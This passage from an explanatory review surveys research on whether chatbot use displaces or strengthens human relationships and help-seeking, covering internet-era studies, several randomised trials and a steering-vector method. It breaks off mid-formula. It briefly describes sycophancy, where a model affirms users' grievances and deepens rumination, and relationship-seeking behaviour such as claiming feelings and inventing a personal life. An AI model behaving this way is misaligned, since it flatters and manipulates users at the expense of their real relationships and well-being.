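# How conversational AI affects users' relationships and help-seeking

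## What is being asked, and the theories behind it

Conversational AI is software that replies to written or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best-known products are general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI market a chatbot as a friend, partner or character. People mostly use the assistants to get a task done or a question answered, but some also bring worries and decisions that they might once have taken to a friend, a relative or a doctor. Researchers disagree about how this affects their relationships with other people. One possibility is displacement, in which AI use replaces contact with people or help that people would have given. Another is strengthening, in which AI use leads to more or better contact, as when someone rehearses a hard conversation with a chatbot before having it with the other person.

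Suppose a man is lying awake at one in the morning because he is two months behind with the rent and has told nobody. He can type the problem into a chatbot, which answers within seconds. He can message a friend, who is probably asleep and to whom he would have to admit the debt. Or he can ring a helpline and talk to a trained stranger, perhaps after a wait. He picks the chatbot, which explains sensibly how rent arrears work and adds some kind words. Whether this was good for his relationships depends on which of four outcomes we look at.

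Suppose a man who is behind on his rent talks to a chatbot about it late at night. The conversation could affect four outcomes. The first is loneliness, the feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, and he may feel less lonely afterwards. The second is the time he spends with people. Having little contact with others is called social isolation, and a person can be isolated without feeling lonely. If he would otherwise have met a friend for coffee to discuss the problem, he now spends less time with her. The third is his satisfaction with the people he does see. His friend may interrupt him or start talking about her own rent, and he may compare her with the chatbot, which did neither. The fourth is help-seeking, which means turning to another person with a problem, whether a friend or a professional. The chatbot may give him a referral, a suggestion that he contact a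 particular person or service, and he may ring a debt adviser in the morning. Or its reply may seem good enough that he rings nobody until the eviction notice comes.

So one night's conversation could reduce his loneliness, reduce his contact with friends and make him more likely to see an adviser, all at once. Measured outcomes don't always change together either. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks. Loneliness fell and in-person contact rose, but mood did not change, and the increase in satisfaction with social interactions was just short of statistical significance. Their questionnaires had no scale for help-seeking, which participants mentioned only in written comments.

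### How many people do this

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial that ran in the spring of 2025. In the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI for company, someone to talk to or emotional support. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4% (about 80 people) daily. The odds of using AI this way fell by about 2% with each extra year of age, so they were a little over half as high for someone thirty years older.

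The researchers matched the sample to the census on age, gender and race, but recruited it through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and the respondents had signed up for an AI study. They probably use chatbots more than most people do. On the other hand, the figures are a year and a half old, and AI use has grown since.

The split between products is the more useful finding. Only 5% had used AI designed for companionship, while 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues do not state in their main text whether these are shares of all respondents or only of those who had sought company or support, but the gap is wide either way. The man with the rent arrears is most likely using ChatGPT, which he also used to draft a work email that afternoon, so a theory that covers only companion apps would not apply to him.

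### The rival theories

The oldest theory is that time with a machine replaces time with people, so contact should fall first, then friendships should weaken and loneliness should rise, most of all among heavy users. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to users of Character.AI. The theory's weak point is the assumption that users would otherwise have spent that time with people. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues) followed households that were getting online in 1998 and 1999, and found that the only home activity that declined overall was watching television. AI could even increase time with people, as Zhao and colleagues point out, if an assistant finishes the work sooner and its user spends the saved time with others.

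A second kind of displacement requires little time with the AI. People ask each other for recipes, for advice on which laptop to buy, or for help wording a letter. Such a question may take thirty seconds, but it gives the asker a reason to call and the other person a chance to be useful. An AI assistant answers at any hour and spares the asker the small embarrassment of needing help. On this account, the harm should reach even people who never discuss their feelings with a chatbot, and it should depend more on how many of these requests they take to AI than on how many minutes they spend using it. Some of Zhao and colleagues' participants described going back to relatives and colleagues with such questions. Zhang and colleagues note that when a user turns to a chatbot, friends and family also lose chances for interaction and support of their own.

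Zhang and colleagues also suggest that chatbot use could make people less satisfied with their relationships even if, at least for a time, they spend as many hours with others as before. A chatbot is nearly always available and fits its replies to one person, and someone used to that may come to find the give and take of human relationships tiring. The researchers did not test this possibility.

*Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2007) sets out the stimulation hypothesis for the internet, in opposition to the displacement hypothesis. It proposes that online communication leads to more time with existing friends, which improves those friendships and so raises well-being. In the paper's version of the displacement hypothesis, the first step is reversed and online communication reduces time with friends, so time with friends is the variable to measure. The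 stimulation hypothesis does not carry over neatly to chatbots, because a message to ChatGPT, unlike an instant message to a friend, reaches no other person. AI can stimulate contact only indirectly, by helping the user prepare for a conversation, suggesting a call or freeing an evening, and the user still has to get in touch.

The compensation hypothesis predicts that people with few ties will benefit most from chatbots, because they have little contact to lose and much to gain from a new source of company. The rival "rich get richer" hypothesis predicts that sociable and well-supported people will benefit most, because they make the best use of any new tool. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) tested the preliminary question of whether people with smaller networks turn to chatbots more. Network size had no association with how intensively people used chatbots overall. It had a faint association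 with using them for companionship (a coefficient of −0.03), in the direction the compensation hypothesis predicts, but the results for single people went the other way. Even a strong association would only have shown who seeks a chatbot's company, not who benefits from it. It would also make surveys on the subject harder to interpret, because if lonely people turn to chatbots more, chatbot users will tend to look lonelier even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

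The final theory concerns the "social snack", psychologists' term for a symbol of company, such as a photograph or an old letter, that eases the wish for people without meeting the need behind it. Loneliness should fall and then return, and in the meantime the person makes less effort to see anyone. *I belong but I'm still sad* describes an experiment on people who had just been socially excluded. Those who then saw a Facebook icon sought less friendly contact than those who saw another program's icon. The paper's own finding, that reminders of Facebook raised feelings of belonging but did not help people cope with sadness, fits the metaphor even better. Kirk and colleagues' trial found a somewhat similar pattern, in which mood improved after conversations but social health had not improved after a month.

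Other psychologists doubt that social substitutes are so unsatisfying. Paravati, Naidu and Gabriel (2021), in *From love actually to love actually*, compared 17 social behaviours and found that traditional and nontraditional ways of meeting the need to belong were both associated with good outcomes. Murray (2025), in *When do real world rejections motivate people to seek out symbolic social bonds*, reviews evidence that one-sided bonds with celebrities and fictional characters can satisfy basic needs for connection and soften the effect of rejection in the laboratory. If so, a chatbot might also meet these needs. Neither side's evidence settles the matter for AI, because an icon is much weaker than a conversation and Murray's definition covers only targets that do not interact, which excludes chatbots.

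The table lists what each theory predicts. The entries for help-seeking are inferences from each theory's mechanism, because most of this literature is about contact and well-being.

| Theory | Loneliness | Time with people | Satisfaction with them | Help-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement of time | Rises | Falls, most among heavy users | Falls later, as friendships weaken | Falls if there are fewer occasions to ask |
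| Displacement of favours and questions | Rises slowly | Fewer small exchanges | Little change at first | Falls, beginning with friends and family |
| Stimulation | Falls | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Compensation | Falls, mainly for people with few ties | Little to lose for those people | No clear prediction | Rises where the chatbot is a first step |
| Social snack | Dips, then returns | Falls while the wish for company is dull | No clear prediction | Comes later or not at all |

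### The same dispute over the internet

Researchers have debated most of these theories before. In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave Pittsburgh families a computer and an internet connection, recorded their use and surveyed them over time. *Internet paradox* (1998) reported the results for 169 people in 73 households. The more participants used the internet, the less they talked with their families, the more their social circles shrank, and the lonelier and more depressed they became. The paradox was that they used the internet heavily for communication, which is usually good for people. Newspapers reported the finding under headlines such as "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace" (quoted in *Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide*), and other researchers criticized the measures and the sample.

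Kraut's group surveyed 208 of the original participants again and reported in *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) that the harm had dissipated. Kiesler and colleagues report that loneliness rose with internet use in the first 12 to 18 months but had no association with it afterwards. Depressive symptoms rose with use in the first period and fell with it in the second. Only stress kept rising. Kraut's group also followed 446 people from households that had recently bought a computer or a television, and among them heavier users gained larger social circles and more time face to face with friends and family. Extraverts tended to gain more. Extraverts who used the internet more also became less lonely, while introverts who did so became lonelier, as the "rich get richer" hypothesis predicts and contrary to the compensation hypothesis.

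Short experiments did not resolve the conflict. *In Defense of the Internet* (2002) found that loneliness and depression fell among participants who chatted five times with an anonymous partner. This finding and the Pittsburgh one can both be true, because the experiment covered only a handful of arranged conversations, while the Pittsburgh families had lived with the internet for a year or more.

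By December 2005, when Valkenburg and Peter surveyed 1,210 Dutch 10- to 17-year-olds, the evidence favored the stimulation hypothesis. Respondents who used instant messaging more tended to spend more time with friends, those who spent more time with friends tended to have better friendships, and those with better friendships tended to report greater well-being. Public chatrooms showed no such effect. The correlations were modest, at 0.16, 0.30 and 0.20, and their product, a rough guide to the effect of the whole chain, is about 0.01. Because this was a single survey, the explanation may also be that sociable teenagers messaged more. The friendship scale averaged satisfaction with friends and an item on how often respondents turned to them for support with personal problems, so a teenager who liked her friends as much as ever but had stopped confiding in them would have scored only slightly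 lower.

Valkenburg and Peter (2009), in *Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents*, give two reasons why the findings reversed. First, none of the Pittsburgh participants had internet access before the study, and few of their friends were online, so time on the internet was largely time away from people they knew. Second, the popular tools of the 1990s, such as public chatrooms, connected strangers, whereas instant messaging and social networking sites connected people who were already friends. In the Dutch survey, 91% often or always used instant messaging to talk to existing friends, compared with 37% for chatrooms. A study of 117 low-income adults in the American Midwest, *Impact of Internet use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide*, fits this explanation. Participants were online for 43 minutes a day, sent about three emails a week and used the internet as a source of information.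 Over 16 months, their internet use had no effect on their well-being or social lives.

An early finding about a new technology can therefore be right for its first users and wrong a few years later. This applies to chatbots, which change faster than the internet did. But the best available explanation for why the internet's effects improved is that people's friends came online, and a conversation with ChatGPT doesn't reach a user's friends, even if they all use it too. If early harms from AI fade, it will have to be for another reason, such as better habits or better design.

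Kiesler and colleagues planned a randomised experiment offering free internet service to half of the households that had bought computers. Within six months, 84% of the comparison households had gone online on their own, against 94% of those with the free service, so the researchers had to give up the comparison. Chatbots are now so widespread that a group of non-users is just as hard to keep. This is one reason Zhao and colleagues ran a deactivation experiment, in which they paid randomly chosen users to stop and compared them with users who carried on.

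### How researchers measure loneliness and contact

The UCLA Loneliness Scale, one of two questionnaires that recur in this research, dates from 1978 and has 20 items in its full form. In the 1980 revision, respondents answer "never", "rarely", "sometimes" or "often" to statements such as "I lack companionship" and "No one really knows me well", for one to four points each. Some items, such as "I am an outgoing person", are scored in reverse, so "often" gets one point. Totals range from 20 to 80, and a higher total means more loneliness. Zhao and colleagues used a 1996 version, and Kirk and colleagues used a short form with eight items.

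The questionnaire item "I lack companionship" doesn't specify whose companionship counts. A user who is content with a chatbot's company can truthfully answer "rarely", and his score will improve even if he hasn't seen anyone. That result is fair if the aim is to measure how he feels, but it tells us little about whether chatbots displace human contact.

The Lubben Social Network Scale comes closer to that because it counts people. On its six-item form, respondents report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they feel at ease talking to about private matters, and how many they feel close enough to call on for help. They then answer the same questions about friends. Each answer scores from zero (nobody) to five (nine or more), so totals run from 0 to 30, and researchers commonly take a score below 12 as a sign of isolation. Kirk and colleagues describe the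 scale as a measure of social connectedness and Zhao and colleagues as one of social support, so results under those two names can come from the same questions. The scale measures how many people the man with the rent arrears could ring, but not whether he seeks help by ringing them.

Because studies use different scales, researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores in a group typically vary. If scores on the 20-item loneliness scale have an SD of 10 points, an effect of −0.1 SD is an average drop of one point, the same as moving one of the twenty answers one step, say from "sometimes" to "rarely". If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group would be less lonely than about 54% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Few people would notice so small a change in themselves. The average could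 reflect a slight change in everyone or a large change in a few.

A negative result is an improvement on the loneliness scale but a worsening on the Lubben scale. The meaning of β also depends on the kind of study. In a trial like Zhao and colleagues', it is the difference that the treatment made between two groups. In a survey, it is often a slope, the number of SDs by which the outcome differs between people who are one SD apart in their chatbot use. A slope of −0.1 looks like a trial result of −0.1, but it may only reflect what kind of person uses chatbots a great deal.

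## Trials that ask people to talk with a chatbot

Random assignment avoids this problem. When researchers randomly choose who talks with a chatbot, both groups have similar proportions of lonely and sociable people, so a clear difference at the end most likely comes from the assignment. Four research teams have done this with comparison groups that did something else or nothing. Their results seem to conflict. Loneliness fell after fifteen-minute sessions, did not change in trials of two and three weeks, and rose in a four-week trial.

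### Relief straight after a conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran the shortest experiments, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In April 2023 they recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had them spend fifteen minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with an AI companion called Jessie, some with the same chatbot while believing it was a person, and some with another participant. The rest watched YouTube or did nothing. Everyone rated three items from the UCLA Loneliness Scale, such as "I feel left out", on a 100-point scale before and after the fifteen minutes.

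Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who knowingly chatted with the AI and by 7.1 points among those who chatted with a person, about a quarter of a standard deviation in each case. It fell by 3.1 points among people who watched YouTube, which could have been due to chance, and rose by 4.9 points among people who did nothing. It fell most, by 9.9 points, among people who talked to the chatbot and thought it was human. Participants felt less lonely after talking to the AI than they had expected to.

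The claim that a chatbot relieves loneliness as well as a person does rests on this experiment, which had 54 people in one group and 46 in the other. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits, mostly over one confusing check question, although the results held when they included those people. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points between the chatbot and the human partner. The human partner was also a weak comparison, because this was a stranger typing for fifteen minutes as part of a paid task.

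A year later the team ran a week-long version, with a newer model that could remember earlier conversations. One group talked to Jessie for fifteen minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each session. A control group only rated their loneliness once a day, which took about a minute and a half. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23% against 14%), leaving 314 people in that group and 362 in the control group, but the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts. On average, loneliness was 5.9 points (0.20 SD) lower after a session than before it. The after-session scores were also lower than the control group's over the whole week, and the difference was clear on four of the seven days.

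The before-session scores are a better test of whether the relief lasted. If it had carried over from one day to the next, the chatbot group should have started its later sessions less lonely than the control group. Its before-session scores averaged 36.6 over the week, while the control group scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. So people who talked to Jessie every day seem to have come back about as lonely as people who had only filled in a questionnaire. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that a daily question about one's feelings may itself come across as caring. The version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, also called *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the reductions over the week as momentary.

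The team attributes the relief to people feeling heard, meaning that the other party seemed to take in what they said with attention, empathy and respect. To test this, they gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. One was Jessie, one was a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses, and one would help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 points with the formal assistant, and did not change with the limited chatbot. On a 100-point measure of feeling heard, with items such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", Jessie averaged 71, the formal assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12.

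De Freitas and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between two groups can be explained by an intermediate variable, such as feeling heard. People who talked to Jessie got 6.6 points more relief than people who talked to the formal assistant, and scored 46 points higher on feeling heard. In their model, each extra point of feeling heard went with about 0.13 points of extra relief, so the 46-point difference would account for about 6 of the 6.6 points. Ratings of the chatbot's competence, such as whether it kept track of the conversation, accounted for much less.

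The researchers could randomly assign the chatbots but not the feeling of being heard. Participants rated how heard they felt in the same sitting as their loneliness, and someone who has just cheered up may give the chatbot credit for listening. The formal assistant also does not represent ChatGPT or Claude well. They usually respond to a worry with some warmth, so people who take their troubles to a general-purpose assistant today may get a reply closer to Jessie's.

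In all these sessions, participants might have guessed from the first round of questions what the researchers were looking for, so in a final experiment 713 people answered the loneliness questions only afterwards. They scored 25.6 after talking to Jessie and 36.9 after using the limited chatbot, a gap of 0.40 SD. Frustration with a chatbot that refuses to chat probably doesn't explain the gap, because the limited chatbot hadn't made people noticeably lonelier in the earlier experiment.

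These trials used models that are now old. The 2023 single-session experiment used a variant of GPT-3, and the later ones used an early-2024 version of GPT-4. Current models hold much better conversations, so the immediate relief may be larger today, though it wouldn't necessarily last longer.

### Two weeks with a fellow student, three weeks with Replika

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) tested whether the relief lasts. Li and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia recruited 296 first-semester students and registered their plans in advance. Every day for two weeks, each student either messaged a chatbot called Sam, messaged another first-year student picked at random, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The team had built Sam to be an ideal supportive friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in. Lila Metko adds in the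 newsletter BrainPost that the researchers asked for only one meaningful message a day to either partner.

Students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the trial and again on day 15. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by around 9% for students with a human partner and around 2% for students with the chatbot or the journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students with human partners ended up less lonely. Students did report less negative mood after chatting with the chatbot, Sam, than after writing in the journal. After the trial, the students with human partners were the most likely to continue the routine, and the journal writers were the least likely.

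Li thinks reciprocity made the difference. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. A chatbot gives support without needing any back, so its user never has the experience of mattering to someone. A simpler explanation also fits the data. Loneliness may have fallen because each student had gained an acquaintance at a new university, not because of anything in the messages. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that the human pairs first met briefly face to face, and that about a third exchanged contact details. The team did not vary reciprocity on its own, so the trial can't separate the two explanations.

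Neither explanation affects the comparison between the chatbot and the journal, which is more useful for judging chatbots. Talking with Sam for two weeks reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Most of the students were not very lonely to start with, which left little room for improvement, but those with human partners still became less lonely. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that students have plenty of chances to meet others, and that chatbots might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

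In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. The word games served as a non-social comparison. Participants took time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, and the researchers checked them. Both groups kept to the task on about 6.6 days a week. By the end, 78 people remained in the Replika group and 77 in the other.

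The two groups did not differ significantly in any of the surveys in loneliness or in social health, which was measured by a questionnaire about belonging and satisfaction with activities with other people. They also did not differ in how much they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. After one week and again after two, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, at about 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5 for the word-game players. This difference had disappeared by day 21. It does not fit the "social snack" theory, which predicts that a substitute reduces the wish for company, but it was short-lived and appeared on only one of several measures, so it may not mean much.

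The abstract nevertheless says that the findings "may be cause for concern". This concern comes from a second analysis, which compared people within the Replika group. Participants rated 22 items about whether Replika had consciousness, feelings, intentions and human likeness, as a measure of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that isn't human. People who wanted company more on the first day tended to see Replika as more human (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not. People who saw it as more human also tended to report that it had a greater effect on their social interactions and on their relationships with family and friends (0.52). In a mediation model, anthropomorphism accounted for a little over half of the association between wanting company and reporting social effects. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that anthropomorphism is a key mechanism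 by which chatbots affect human relationships.

The analysis doesn't establish that seeing Replika as human made the conversations more helpful. The researchers randomly assigned who used Replika, but not who saw it as human, so the correlation has the same limits as one from a survey. People who found the conversations helpful may have come to see Replika as more human, or some people may give high ratings to whatever they are asked about.

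The word-game players' responses give good reason to doubt high ratings of social effects. Some players attributed human qualities to the games, perhaps because a puzzle can feel like an opponent, and those who did also reported greater social effects. In the mediation model, this association was as strong for the word games (0.31) as for Replika (0.30), yet it is hard to believe that attributing human qualities to Wordle changes anyone's friendships. The link between wanting company and seeing the product as human is more credible because it appeared only in the Replika group.

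Participants rated whether their daily task had helped or harmed their social lives, and the main analysis measured "impact" as how far each answer was from neutral, in either direction. When the researchers took direction into account, people who saw Replika as more human reported more helpful effects. But their scores on the separate social health questionnaire were no different from anyone else's.

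### Four weeks of personal conversations

The largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), ran in France in early 2026 with 12,365 adults from an online survey panel. The researchers asked half of them to talk briefly with an AI about their personal lives at least once a day for 28 days. According to the trial's *Questionnaire*, this group could discuss their day, feelings, goals or worries, use any AI tool, and talk for as long as they wanted. The control group used AI as usual but noted each day whether they had talked to one about personal matters. The researchers never saw the conversations, and participants kept their own count of the days on which they had them.

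People asked to talk with an AI used it considerably more for social and emotional purposes. They also became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, reported more depressive feelings, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that they also spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they rated their AI conversations as pleasant, and on average more pleasant than the control group rated theirs.

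Participants recalled how many of the past seven lunches and dinners they had eaten alone, and how often they had met friends or relatives from outside the household. The dinners matter most for judging whether chatbots displace time with other people, because dinners alone can be counted, even if only from memory, while a loneliness score can rise because someone has started to think about loneliness.

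The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and a trial this large can detect very small effects. In their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers estimated that they could reliably detect effects as small as 0.06 SD if 8,000 people finished. On a loneliness scale with an SD of 10 points, that is 0.6 points. The harm could therefore be consistent across outcomes but too small for most participants to notice.

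The planned analysis counts everyone the researchers asked to talk with an AI, including those who seldom did. This keeps the two groups comparable, because people who follow instructions for a month may differ from those who don't. But the result is the effect of being asked to talk with an AI. If many people skipped days, the effect on those who talked every day was probably larger.

Dropout could also distort the result, for instance if people who enjoyed the conversations least were the first to leave. The team expected to lose about a fifth of the sample. A pilot with 1,000 people had shown no difference in dropout between the groups. The plan also included Lee bounds, a check that trims the group with fewer dropouts to estimate how far the result could shift.

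Before collecting the data, Fréget and colleagues wrote down why the effect might go either way. Daily conversations might help people put their worries into words and cope with them, making them readier to see others. Or the conversations might encourage people to dwell on problems, while the AI became a comfortable alternative to company. The results favour the second account. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong rumination, and leave someone slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

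This mechanism involves sycophancy, a model's habit of affirming the user's views whether or not they are sound. A woman who complains to ChatGPT about her sister and is told that her anger is understandable may put off the phone call that would have settled the quarrel. Participants reported whose side the AI took when they discussed a conflict, but the trial did not vary the AI's replies. It therefore shows that asking people to talk with the chatbot did harm, but not which part of the conversation caused it.

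### Why the results differ

The trials differ in several ways at once, as the table shows. The group sizes for the two-week and four-week trials assume an even split.

| Trial | People in the chatbot group | Comparison | When people rated their loneliness | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one session | 54 | Another person, YouTube or nothing | Straight after | Fell, about as much as with a person |
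| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 314 | Answering questions only | Before and after each session | Lower after sessions |
| Li, two weeks | About 100 | A fellow student or a journal | Day 15 | No better than with a journal |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | 78 | Word games | Days 7, 14 and 21 | No difference |
| Fréget and colleagues, four weeks | About 6,200 | Carrying on as usual | After four weeks | Rose |

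Much of the disagreement comes from when the trials measured loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt at the end of a conversation, while the French participants reported how lonely they had felt over the past two weeks. A conversation can easily make someone feel less lonely when it ends without changing how lonely they feel over two weeks. The UBC students' mood was better after chatting, but they showed no benefit for loneliness on day 15.

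Timing explains why the benefit disappears but not why the French participants ended up worse off. The choice of comparison group may explain that. In the fifteen-minute sessions, De Freitas and colleagues told everyone to avoid other social activity, so the chatbot could not replace time with friends. Guingrich and Graziano's control group played word games for the same ten minutes a day that the other group spent with Replika. If those ten minutes replaced time with other people, they did so in both groups, and the comparison would not show the loss. The French control group kept up their usual lives and social contact, so displacement could show up in the results.

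Lost time probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because people in the French trial could keep their conversations as short as they liked. If the conversations led people to eat dinner alone more often, they probably did so by changing people's mood or removing a reason to contact someone. The French trial also combined talking to an AI with daily self-examination, and a month of self-examination alone might make some people lonelier. The UBC journal group was a partial control for this, since those students also had to write something each day, and the chatbot did no worse than the journal. A French group that kept a diary would have shown how much of the harm came from the AI.

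Sample size also matters, because a small trial has low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a small effect. The smallest effect that could be reliably detected is 0.06 SD in the French trial, but the same calculation gives about 0.45 SD for Guingrich and Graziano's trial and about 0.4 SD for a comparison between two of the UBC groups. On a scale with an SD of 10 points, that is about half a point for the French trial and four or five points for the other two. The results of the two smaller trials therefore make a large benefit or a large harm unlikely, but they neither test the French result nor conflict with it, because they are compatible with a harm as small as the French trial could detect.

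How lonely participants are at the start may matter too. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a trial of 120 severely lonely college students, in which the half who used Replika reported less loneliness afterwards. The compensation hypothesis predicts this for people with few ties. But those students followed a detailed plan that included psychological assessments and academic help as well as conversation, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from having company. The French team planned a much larger test of whether initial loneliness matters, comparing participants who began the trial lonelier with those who began it less lonely.

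All these participants talked to a chatbot because a researcher had asked them to. In the French trial, they had to find something personal to say every day for four weeks, even when nothing was wrong. Some of them would never have confided in an AI otherwise, and the average effect includes them. Someone who turns to a chatbot only on a bad night may get the relief without the daily brooding. But people who choose freely could also fare worse, because those most drawn to a chatbot's company may use it for hours, while these trials required no more than about fifteen minutes a day. To learn how chatbots affect people who choose to use them, like the man with the rent arrears, researchers would have to recruit existing users and change how much they use them.

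## Trials that change how the chatbot behaves

Other trials have everyone talk to a chatbot and vary how it behaves. Researchers might randomly assign half the participants a warm model and half a formal one, and ask both groups to talk to it for ten minutes a day for a month. If the group with the warm model ends up lonelier than the other group, the model's manner is the likely cause. The French trial compared talking to an AI with carrying on as usual, so it couldn't show which aspect of talking to the AI caused any difference between the groups.

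Comparing chatbots with one another, like comparing Replika with word games, can't show whether both groups lose time with friends. These trials can therefore identify which behaviour matters when someone is already talking to a chatbot, but they provide little evidence on whether that person would be better off not talking to one. Three teams have run large trials of this kind, each lasting three or four weeks. One varied the chatbot's voice and the topic of conversation, another varied how strongly the model encouraged users to bond with it, and the third varied how readily it agreed with them.

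### Voice, topic and amount of use

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used OpenAI's GPT-4o for four weeks. Seven of the eleven authors worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. The researchers assigned each participant to type to the chatbot, speak with a neutral-voiced version or speak with a version that had a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Crossing the three modes with the three types of conversation gave nine groups of about 109 people. This design let the researchers compare everyone who typed with everyone who spoke, whatever they talked about, and compare topics in the same way.

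The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about eleven per person per day. The team measured loneliness, socialising with other people, problematic use of the chatbot and emotional dependence, meaning needing the chatbot for comfort so much that its absence causes distress. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of these four outcomes.

The trial had about 327 people in each mode, so by the same calculation as in the last section, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 SD between two modes. A voice therefore probably doesn't have a large effect on loneliness, but the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as those the French team was looking for.

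The finding that made the news was that people who used the chatbot more, whichever group they were in, tended to be lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less social by the end of the four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot but let participants decide how much to use it, so this comparison is no stronger than one from a survey.

Suppose two women in the trial are equally lonely on the first day. In the second week, one of them splits up with her boyfriend. She spends her evenings talking to the chatbot, sees less of the friends she shared with him, and reports more loneliness at the end of the month. The other woman's life goes on as before, and she uses the chatbot for a few minutes a day. In the data, heavy use goes with rising loneliness, although the break-up caused both. Adjusting for initial loneliness would not help, because the women were equally lonely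 at the start. The chatbot may also have made the first woman lonelier, but the researchers can't separate its effect from that of the break-up because they didn't also assign the amount of use at random.

The first version of the paper's abstract, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, that this advantage shrank at high levels of use, and that personal topics slightly increased loneliness. The October 2025 version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but it does report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Claims that the trial shows voice protects against loneliness, or that personal conversation causes it, rely on the superseded abstract.

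Nolan (2025), *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*, ran in Fortune with a summary telling people who rely on ChatGPT for companionship that "It might be making you lonelier." The word "might" is fair, but the sentence still presents a correlation as a possible effect of ChatGPT and leaves out other possible explanations. Fang was more careful. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, she was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm. The study had not controlled the amount of use as a main factor and had no group that went without a chatbot.

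### How a steering vector sets the dose

Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's relationship-seeking, their term for behaviour that invites a bond with the user, such as claiming to have feelings, joking, sharing invented details of a personal life, and expressing personal investment in the user. They wanted to raise and lower this behaviour by measured amounts.

The researchers changed the model's behaviour with a steering vector, which alters its internal activations, because participants can undo a written instruction such as "be warm and friendly" by asking for something else. When simulated users said things like "act more like a tool" midway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by around four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. This would have undermined the trial, since people who disliked their assigned version could have talked it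 into behaving like another.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents each word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer changes what the later layers compute, and therefore which reply the model is likely to give.

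To find the right list of numbers, Kirk and colleagues had three language models write thousands of test conversations, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. If a user mentions a hard day at work, for instance, the first reply might be that the model had been hoping to hear from her, and the second might be a short list of ways to unwind. After discarding the poorer examples and splitting the longer conversations at each turn, they had about 16,000 pairs of replies.

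They then adjusted the vector, while leaving the model itself alone, until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and the avoiding ones less so, and subtracting it did the reverse. Write S for the change that the vector makes to the log-probability of the seeking reply, and A for the change it makes to that of the avoiding reply. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

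loss = −log σ(d × β × (S − A))

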